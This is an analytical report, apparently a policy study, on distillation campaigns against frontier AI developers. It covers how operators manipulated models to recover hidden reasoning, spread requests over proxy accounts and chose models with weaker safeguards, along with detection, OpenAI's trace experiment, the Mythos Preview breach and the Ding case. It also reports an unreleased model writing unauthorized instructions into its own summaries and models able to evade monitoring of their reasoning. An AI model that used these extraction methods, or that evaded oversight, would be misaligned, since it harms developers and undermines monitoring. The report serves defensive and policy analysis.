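Zhipu's campaign is a test of whether filters protect specific abilities. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable's work on cybersecurity problems. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. It turned to another American laboratory's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these two models expressly because they judged the models' safeguards to be weaker.

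The filters seem to have worked in that case, but they may protect less than they appear to. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning carrying over from one field to another. It published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the effect is large, a thief could gain some of a withheld model's most sensitive abilities from transcripts of ordinary mathematics and programming.

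### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning before sending it to outside users' software. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes a campaign whose operators tried to get the models to write out this reasoning in readable form. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary requests, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

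OpenAI traced the activity back to 1 July. It started at a low volume and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern. Further investigation found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and the company declined to provide more "for security reasons". The requests were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI left out the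 success rate, the models involved and the number of users with links to Moonshot.

The claim that such attacks could work has better support. In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and reported the weakness. OpenAI confirmed the routes they had found. After the three companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks. Anthropic separately reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by a related method.

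Even if all 16,000 requests had succeeded, they would have yielded only 2 percent as many samples as the reference corpus. The experiments with about a thousand examples suggest that a set this size could still be useful to a student with a strong base. OpenAI has run experiments to test how much the reasoning itself adds.

### How the developers noticed

Similarities between accounts exposed many of the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. In all three February campaigns, the prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but a campaign is much easier to recognise when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands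 of times.

Most of the laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access and hide where requests come from. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic linked accounts through their network addresses and infrastructure. It used request metadata to identify the laboratories, tracing some requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matching others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

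The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for further signs, including heavy use relative to the number of subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and enterprise-scale traffic. They also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

The number of requests per account was often a poor signal. The table shows exchanges per account per day, calculated from reported figures. The first row covers Alibaba's busiest day, and the third uses the totals Anthropic disclosed in June, as given by SCSP.

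| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | 3,500 | 3 million in a day | 860 |
| Zhipu, collection and cleaning of reasoning | 273 | 770,609 in 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million in 45 days | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customers | 5,380 | 300,000 in 10 days | 6 |
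| Requests to OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 in 2 days | 2 |

These are rough averages, and some accounts did more than others. The Zhipu average also depends on the assumption that all the counted exchanges went through the 273 accounts. But a quota that allowed normal work would not have stopped the campaigns in the lower rows. An account that sends two or six requests a day looks like a casual user's, and Anthropic and OpenAI could recognise it only by its links to thousands of other accounts or by the content of its prompts.

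An insider has one identity, or perhaps a few, so he couldn't spread his requests over thousands of accounts. Collecting 800,000 samples in a year through one identity would mean collecting about 2,200 a day. But he wouldn't need proxies, false names or stolen payment cards, so the developer couldn't use those signals to detect him. Whether his volume stood out would depend on how much his colleagues and their agents normally use the model, and on what the developer logs.

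Detection also took time and did not permanently stop the collection. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, which gave Anthropic an unusually complete view of the campaign. But others replaced banned accounts within hours, according to Just Security. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second pool.

### The agencies' claims about DeepSeek and Kimi K3

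In the joint advisory, the agencies claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. That total is of the same order of magnitude as the reference corpus, though it covers six companies and many teacher models. The agencies say Z.AI alone took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

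The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of twelve source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. At most four of the twelve existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several periods of collection. Either way, the list is not evidence that DeepSeek distilled the original R1 from all twelve models.

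The advisory also states that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. That is enough time to fine-tune a model on new transcripts, but far too little to build a frontier model from scratch. If the claim is true, Fable's answers probably improved a model that Moonshot had already mostly trained.

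According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the White House had made a similar accusation earlier. Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaign in some detail but doesn't mention Fable data, so for now the claim about K3 rests on the agencies' word. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish, and Moonshot could have bought transcripts from resellers.

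The July requests to OpenAI don't help settle the question. They peaked more than a week after K3's release, so most of them could only have contributed to a later model or update.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount a laboratory collects is a poor measure of what it gains. In the s1 experiment, training on 1,000 selected samples worked almost as well as training on all 59,000. A laboratory that collected 100 million exchanges could learn a lot from a small fraction of them and little from the rest.

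Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if America uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware. The article also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its own models. Companies outside China evidently train on other companies' outputs too, though this case differs from the alleged campaigns if Thinking Machines had permission.

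Nobody independent appears to have published a numerical estimate of how much of the Chinese models' gains came from distillation. SCSP, which is worried about the campaigns, recognises that some of the gains came from genuine engineering and warns that benchmark scores cannot separate these from gains due to distillation. It compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

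The Chinese models came closest to the frontier before the large campaigns that Anthropic counted in 2026. This timing is evidence against the volume of distillation directly explaining why the gap narrowed. Distillation may still have worked, since the American models were improving too and the gap might otherwise have been wider.

Some of the benefit may not have come from distillation. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. This skilled engineering help would have sped up their work even if no model had been trained on Claude's answers. To separate the two effects, a laboratory would have to train the same base model with and without the collected answers, and only the accused laboratories have the data to do that for their own models.

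## OpenAI's experiment on what reasoning traces add

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a controlled comparison of two student models distilled from the same teacher. One student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other from what customers normally see. An insider may be able to read the exact traces, so the difference between the two students roughly measures how much that access helps him.

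OpenAI hides the full trace from customers because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. The trace also shows which approaches the model abandoned and which mistakes it corrected. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes research by the security firm Xint, which says these details make the trace much richer training data than the answer.

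### Two students of one teacher

The teacher, a model from OpenAI's most capable line, the Astra class, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained student. It trained the first on the teacher's final responses, tool interactions and reasoning summaries, and the second on the same material with the exact reasoning traces in place of the summaries. Both copies then went through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

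OpenAI tested the students on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another test of cyber skills. It also varied how much a student could write while working on a task (the inference budget), up to about 520,000 tokens. The scores below are percentages from OpenAI's chart, as reported in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

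| Stage and budget | Test | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, largest budget | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuning only, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| With reinforcement learning, largest budget | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| With reinforcement learning, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

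After fine-tuning alone, the student with exact traces generally did better. After reinforcement learning, it did better only at the largest budget, while the other student did better at smaller ones, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) also reports.

The larger budget added 22 points to the exact-trace student's ExploitBench score but only 8 to the other student's. Perhaps the exact traces taught the student to work through a problem at the teacher's length, which lowers its score when the budget is too small for it to finish. The scores are consistent with that explanation but aren't a test of it.

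The largest budget is probably the one that matters to someone stealing cyber skills. Even at the list price of $40 per million tokens, 520,000 tokens cost about $21, which is very little for a working exploit.

Reinforcement learning raised scores more than exact traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, it added 29 points to the summary student's score and 25 to the exact-trace student's, shrinking the exact-trace student's lead from 12 points to 8. On ExploitBench, that lead grew from 6 points to 10. After reinforcement learning, the summary student still scored about three quarters as high as the exact-trace student on ExploitBench and about four fifths as high on SEC-bench Pro. Hiding traces therefore slows a distiller down, but one who can also do reinforcement learning can achieve most of the same performance without them.

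*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, notes that studies comparing reinforcement learning with distillation have produced conflicting results, which makes it unclear where the value of a frontier model's traces comes from.

### How far the result reaches

The teacher did permitted, defensive work, but the tests measured skills that an attacker could use. OpenAI concluded that a lot of full reasoning, even from authorised tasks, can teach a student skills that go beyond those tasks. If so, an insider wouldn't need to ask a withheld model for anything suspicious. Anthropic has made a similar claim about skills carrying over between fields, but gave no figures. OpenAI's figures support that claim only for neighbouring fields, since finding a bug and exploiting it have a lot in common.

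The experiment used one student and one training recipe, and OpenAI says it will test others. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor OKDIARIO gives the student's size, the number of transcripts or the student's scores before fine-tuning. Without those numbers, readers can't tell how much the student learned from the summaries alone, or how the experiment compares with the reference corpus.

OpenAI measured these results itself, and it sells the teacher model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hiding reasoning traces protects the public. In the same document, it supports sanctions on foreign distillers and tighter controls on chip exports. But it also published the small-budget results, which weaken its case.

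### Learning without traces, or with damaged ones

Independent researchers have found similar effects in other tasks. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained students to operate websites. The student completed 41.5 percent of tasks on the WebArena benchmark with the teacher's reasoning left in the transcripts, and 33.6 percent with it removed.

Cutting the reasoning short hurt the student's performance more than removing it. The student scored 31.0 percent when the researchers kept 500 characters of each block of reasoning, and 26.8 percent when they kept 250. The researchers suggest that the student learned to stop mid-thought. Someone who has stolen only fragments of traces might therefore do better to train a student without them.

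The same researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget and got a much worse student, at 24.4 percent. They hypothesise that the teacher did more of its reasoning internally and wrote less of it into the visible transcript. If they are right, distillation from visible transcripts will work less well as models do more of their reasoning internally.

Summaries of a teacher's reasoning can recover much of the benefit lost when the full reasoning is withheld. Kopiczko and colleagues trained students on a teacher's actions with the reasoning left blank, and added a term to the training loss that kept each student close to its original behaviour. The students still reasoned in their own style but acted like the teacher. With an open model as the teacher, training on actions alone raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on AppWorld from 7 to 18 percent, and adding short summaries of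 the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35 percent. Developers show summaries to customers who ask for the reasoning.

A student trained only on answers may also generalise worse. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a model trained on the answers to one set of multi-step questions improved from 34.2 to 56.2 percent on that set, but fell from 51.6 to 47.9 percent on a similar set. Training on written reasoning raised the first score less, to 42.6 percent, but did not lower the second, which was 52.1 percent. The reasoning came from the student's own attempts, so the experiment supports training on written reasoning in general but didn't test traces from a stronger teacher. Still, it suggests traces matter more to someone who wants a broad copy than to someone who wants one skill.

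### Protecting traces from outsiders

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) describes the weakness that had let researchers recover hidden reasoning from three developers' models. OpenAI fixed another weakness in October after Xint reported it.

OpenAI tested its strengthened protections with six attacker models, which tried to extract reasoning and adapted their attempts to the responses. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

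OpenAI trained the newer model to refuse such requests. Separate models called classifiers check what users send and what the model returns, including any data it passes to outside tools. OpenAI also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone rewrites an earlier message.

This last measure also hurts honest developers, whose software often shortens or edits old messages. The model must then redo its reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic says its classifiers block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, while OpenAI's document gives no such figure.

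If every attempt had a 0.9 percent chance of success, collecting 800,000 traces would take about 89 million attempts, compared with 3.5 million at the old rate. But a distiller who finds one reliable trick can reuse it, as the unnamed laboratory that tested 12,000 requests on Claude did, so a low average success rate offers less protection than it would if 89 million attempts were really needed.

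### Who can read traces inside

The attacker models had only the information an outside user can see, so the test doesn't measure the risk from staff. An insider with a tool that displays traces doesn't need to trick the model into revealing them.

OpenAI uses software to monitor its models' reasoning traces for misbehaviour, and it has warned that Astra-class models could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions. The people who build the monitors and investigate their alarms presumably read traces too, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people have access. A developer could strip traces from any output that leaves a sealed enclave, but then the monitors would have to run inside the enclave.

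Reasoning traces may become less useful to thieves. In a speech reported in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on post-training at the Chinese company ByteDance, said he expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of text, and the remaining text to become stranger and harder to read. He was explaining why ByteDance chooses not to distil, so he had some reason to play down the benefits. But he also said that adding several trillion tokens of good distilled data would quickly and greatly improve a model. He gave that figure as an illustration, and it is hundreds of times the size of the reference corpus.

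### Token probabilities

Some staff may also be able to get the teacher's probability for each token. These probabilities give feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole attempt. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) argues that this dense feedback makes training much more efficient.

The student may need very little feedback from the teacher. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) reports experiments on nine teacher-student pairs solving mathematical problems. In most cases, feedback on only one or two tokens per attempt, about 0.05 percent of the total, matched or beat feedback on every token. The teacher must still process the attempt up to a chosen token to give a probability for it, so an insider would make just as many queries but have much less data to remove.

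Saving the teacher's probability for every token at every position is impractical. If the teacher had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and each probability took two bytes, one position in a text would need 400 kilobytes, and the reference corpus would need 2 petabytes, 100,000 times the size of its plain text. Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, at six bytes each, would reduce this to 600 gigabytes. That is still 30 times the size of the text, and a developer watching for large transfers would be more likely to notice it than the text alone.

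Public evidence that OpenAI staff can obtain token probabilities is indirect. In the newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi notes that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the actual tokens in a test text, so somebody at OpenAI must be able to compute them, though that could be a small team with special tools.

### Grades and reward scores

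Developers train reward models to score answers, and use the scores in reinforcement learning. A good reward model would help a thief most on tasks where no program can check the answer. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes distillation as a source for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and several of the Chinese laboratories already used Claude as a grader.

A grade with an explanation is more useful to a student model than a score alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that a grader's reasoning reveals its criteria, how it finds errors and how it weighs one quality against another. The student can learn to make these judgements itself, and then depends less on the teacher.

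A bare score takes a few bytes, so 800,000 of them would fit in a few megabytes, and a limit on the amount of text leaving the company would hardly affect them. But like a teacher's corrections, the scores go out of date as the student improves.

No public experiment seems to have measured how much a withheld model's grades would help a student model that already had the withheld model's answers. In OpenAI's study, the rewards came from checking whether answers were correct. The staff who run reinforcement learning must have access to some reward models, but developers don't appear to have disclosed how widely they share those models.

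### Versions without safeguards and unfinished models

Refusals leave gaps in a distiller's data. A version of the model without refusal training would fill those gaps, because it would carry out a whole attack and produce a transcript of each step. Laboratories need such versions, or something close to them, to find out what a model can do.

Some outside organizations have also run models with their safeguards disabled. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did so with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed. The disabled safeguards may only have been filters around the models, so the institute may not have used versions that never learned to refuse.

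GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, so most of the tokens were probably text the model reread at each step, not text it wrote. About 70 such runs would use as many tokens as the whole reference corpus contains but cover far fewer situations than its 800,000 samples. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between students trained on a teacher that refuses requests and students trained on one that doesn't. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the difference may be smaller than expected, because its students learned from defensive work.

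Developers also save checkpoints, copies of a model's weights at intermediate stages of training, and staff query these to see how training is going. A checkpoint can be a good teacher. An unfinished version of R1 wrote most of DeepSeek's training set, and a student of the same size matched that version. An earlier checkpoint might suit a small student better if the finished model is too advanced for the student to learn from.

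OpenAI reported in September that an internal, unreleased model had occasionally written unauthorised instructions into its own summaries during training, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Someone had to inspect those outputs to find the instructions, so some people see what OpenAI's unfinished models write. A person with that access could start collecting a new model's answers before the company decided whether to release it.

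## Trusted access misused: Claude Mythos Preview and the Google trade-secrets case

In two recent cases, people misused access that a technology company had given on trust. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment while Anthropic was withholding the model from the public. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI data centres.

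Neither case is known to involve distillation. The outsiders queried a withheld model, but nothing public suggests that they trained another model on its answers. Ding took engineering documents. The cases are direct evidence of how long misuse of trusted access can last and how it comes to light, but applying them to an insider who saves a model's answers requires inference.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

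Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their own software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and reports that around 40 more organisations had access.

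Many more people than that could use the model. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, put the number in the thousands and said a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Nevo's arithmetic supports him, since with 2,000 users, each trusted with 99.8 percent confidence, the chance of at least one leak is about 98 percent.

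Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which first reported the breach on 21 April, says the group gained access on the day of the announcement. Its members belonged to a private online channel that gathers information about unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they combined this member's credentials with information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, and then guessed the model's location.

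It isn't clear whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos Preview or only other Anthropic systems, so he may have been an insider who let intruders in, or partly an intruder himself.

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was real and lasted at least two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. This wording suggests it learned of the problem from journalists, though it may have known earlier. Anthropic had found no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own core systems. The group's source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed this.

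In late April, VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off the access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation since. Its September report on distillation mentioned no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, so Anthropic presumably did not see the group's activity as one.

### What the group could have collected

The group said that it was curious and that it used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Nobody has published the number of queries the group made, so outsiders can't check this account.

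Collecting the reference corpus of 5 billion tokens in two weeks would have meant generating about 4,100 tokens per second continuously. At Anthropic's announced price for Mythos Preview, $125 per million output tokens, this would have cost about $45,000 a day, and somebody would probably have questioned the bill. But a set of 1,000 samples, the size that worked surprisingly well in the s1 experiment, would have taken only about 450,000 tokens a day over the same two weeks and cost about $780 in total. A handful of regular users could plausibly have generated that much without standing out.

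The transcripts could still be of some use to a distiller even if the group avoided cybersecurity prompts. A record of a model building a website is a programming example, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that training on full reasoning from permitted tasks can give a student model skills beyond those tasks. However, the group may not have seen full reasoning, and simple websites would be poor material for teaching difficult skills.

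Lindner went further and argued that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China must already have done so. He offered no evidence, and the success of hobbyists who had a contractor among them does little to show that a state's spies have succeeded too. The spies may be more capable, but they also have to find someone with access.

A developer's suppliers may also hold valuable data. Hackers allegedly took around 4 terabytes from Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models and handles data from model developers. That is 200 times the size of the reference corpus as plain text, but it included job candidates' profiles and personal information. Tom's Hardware does not report that it contained answers from an unreleased model.

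These outlets describe people sharing access to Mythos Preview among themselves. None alleges that the contractor or anyone else in the group sold access or the model's outputs. A seller would probably have found buyers, since SenseTime was already paying for transcripts of Claude's public models.

### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that coordinates thousands of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he began uploading such documents to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. It gives the fullest account of the theft, though a conviction does not confirm every detail in an indictment.

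Prosecutors divided the stolen secrets into seven categories, covering Google's own AI chips, its systems built around graphics processors bought from other companies, and its custom networking hardware. They did not accuse the defendant of taking a model's weights.

Estimates of how much he took grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, from March 2024, mentions more than 500 files, while the later indictment mentions more than 1,000. The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged he took over 1,200 documents, which totaled more than 14,000 pages and contained 105 trade secrets. After the trial, the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gave a figure of more than 2,000 pages, presumably counting only those that contained the trade secrets.

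Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large models. One of Zhisuan's documents referred to experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

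### What Google's monitoring missed

Google logged certain transfers out of its network, including uploads to file-sharing services. Ding copied text from the source files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection, probably because the monitoring software no longer recognised the originals.

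Google also compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges, and it automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, midway through the period when he was uploading files. When he went back the following winter, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building on three days in December to make it look as if he was at work. A login from China on those days should have set off an alert, but the indictment doesn't mention one.

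On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account, and this time Google's monitoring caught it within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any confidential material. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, and Google apparently didn't look for them.

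According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. That puts the download after he signed the statement. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

Google discovered the main theft only after it learned, around 29 December, that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his past network activity, which showed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The first upload was by then 19 months old. Google had kept this evidence but had not searched it, even after catching him with other files. In January 2024 the FBI searched his home and found more than 1,000 confidential files in his first personal account.

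### Verdict and sentence

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In closing arguments, his lawyer said of the documents that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

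In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the other seven, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. He found that prosecutors had not proved Ding had the Chinese government in mind while copying the files. Prosecutors had used Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme as evidence of his aims, but it dates from December 2023, more than seven months after the main uploads ended.

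On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each trade-secret count. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. The government is appealing the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

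His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that losing his career and possibly being removed from the United States would deter others. The judge thought a sentence without prison would be too light, partly because of deterrence. It's hard to say how much a year in prison would deter someone who could sell a frontier model's abilities and leave the country before his employer noticed.

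### From copied files to saved answers

Ding was allowed to read the documents, but his job gave him no reason to upload them to a personal account, so Google could treat any such upload as suspicious. A researcher who queries a withheld model all day and saves the answers on a company machine is doing his job, so the first clearly suspicious act may be taking the answers out of the company. If he works for a contractor, he may not even need to do that, because the answers may already be on a machine the developer doesn't control.

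The researcher would also have a better excuse than Ding had. Researchers keep transcripts to compare models, reproduce results and train monitoring software. An investigator who found 10,000 saved conversations would have to work out which ones the researcher needed for his work, and he might have needed most of them.

At 3,000 characters a page, Ding's 14,000 pages would come to about 42 megabytes, or 10 million tokens. The reference corpus is nearly 500 times larger, so a thief couldn't realistically move it by pasting text into notes. But a thousand samples of 6,250 tokens would fill only about 8,300 pages, so Ding could have taken a small, well-chosen training set by the same method he used for a year without being caught.

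Stolen transcripts might also be useful sooner than stolen designs. Ding, whose start-up is now defunct, would have needed thousands of chips and a team of engineers to benefit from Google's documents. A laboratory that already has a good base model could start fine-tuning it on transcripts within days.

Because the developer runs the model, it can record every prompt and answer along with the identity of whoever made the query. Unlike Google, it doesn't have to use network traffic to reconstruct what somebody took. But Google's experience suggests that such records are of little use until somebody has a reason to search them.

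Both cases came to light partly because the people involved drew attention to themselves. Ding promoted his company at an investor conference, and the Mythos group demonstrated its access to a journalist. Someone quietly selling transcripts to a laboratory would have no reason to do either. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still took a year and a half to find it. More careful insiders may have gone unnoticed, but we can't infer how many from these cases.

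### The legal status of a model's outputs

Lawyers disagree about whether distillation is theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, argues that it generally is not. Copyright is of little help to the developer because a distiller doesn't copy the model's code and American law doesn't recognise an AI system as an author. Patent law is also a poor fit because training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

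Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from a public model, so Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim based on them would very probably fail. He makes an exception for full non-public reasoning, agent traces and token probabilities, but wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained them. Anthropic has since reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning, so the exception may already matter for public models.

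It matters much more for a withheld model. An insider may have access to all the material Sokhansanj lists, and even the model's ordinary answers are unavailable to the public. By his reasoning, a developer would have a far stronger trade-secret claim against an employee who took those answers than against an outside customer. Sokhansanj was writing about public models, so this is an inference from his argument.

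The closest precedent he discusses is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass copying of online insurance quotes. He sees it as the outer limit of such claims, partly because it also involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. A stolen archive of a withheld model's answers would support a stronger claim in one way, because the public couldn't look up any of the answers.

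The developer would still have to show that it had guarded the answers. In the Ding case, prosecutors listed Google's security guards, badge readers, transfer monitoring, staff training, confidentiality agreements and rule that only employees who needed the documents could open them. Ding's lawyers nevertheless argued that the documents didn't qualify as trade secrets. A developer that let thousands of employees, contractors and partners query the model and keep its answers would give a defence lawyer a stronger basis for that argument.

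In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, depends on whether someone entered a part of a system that was off limits to him, regardless of his purpose. An insider who queries a model he is allowed to use therefore probably doesn't break this law, even if he intends to sell the answers, but an intruder using someone else's login probably does. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records.

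The Mythos group's conduct looks closer to *Cuomo*, though a court would need to know how its members got in and what the contractor was permitted to do. Ding's case fits the insider pattern. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, and the indictment has no hacking charge.

### Should policy target access or outputs?

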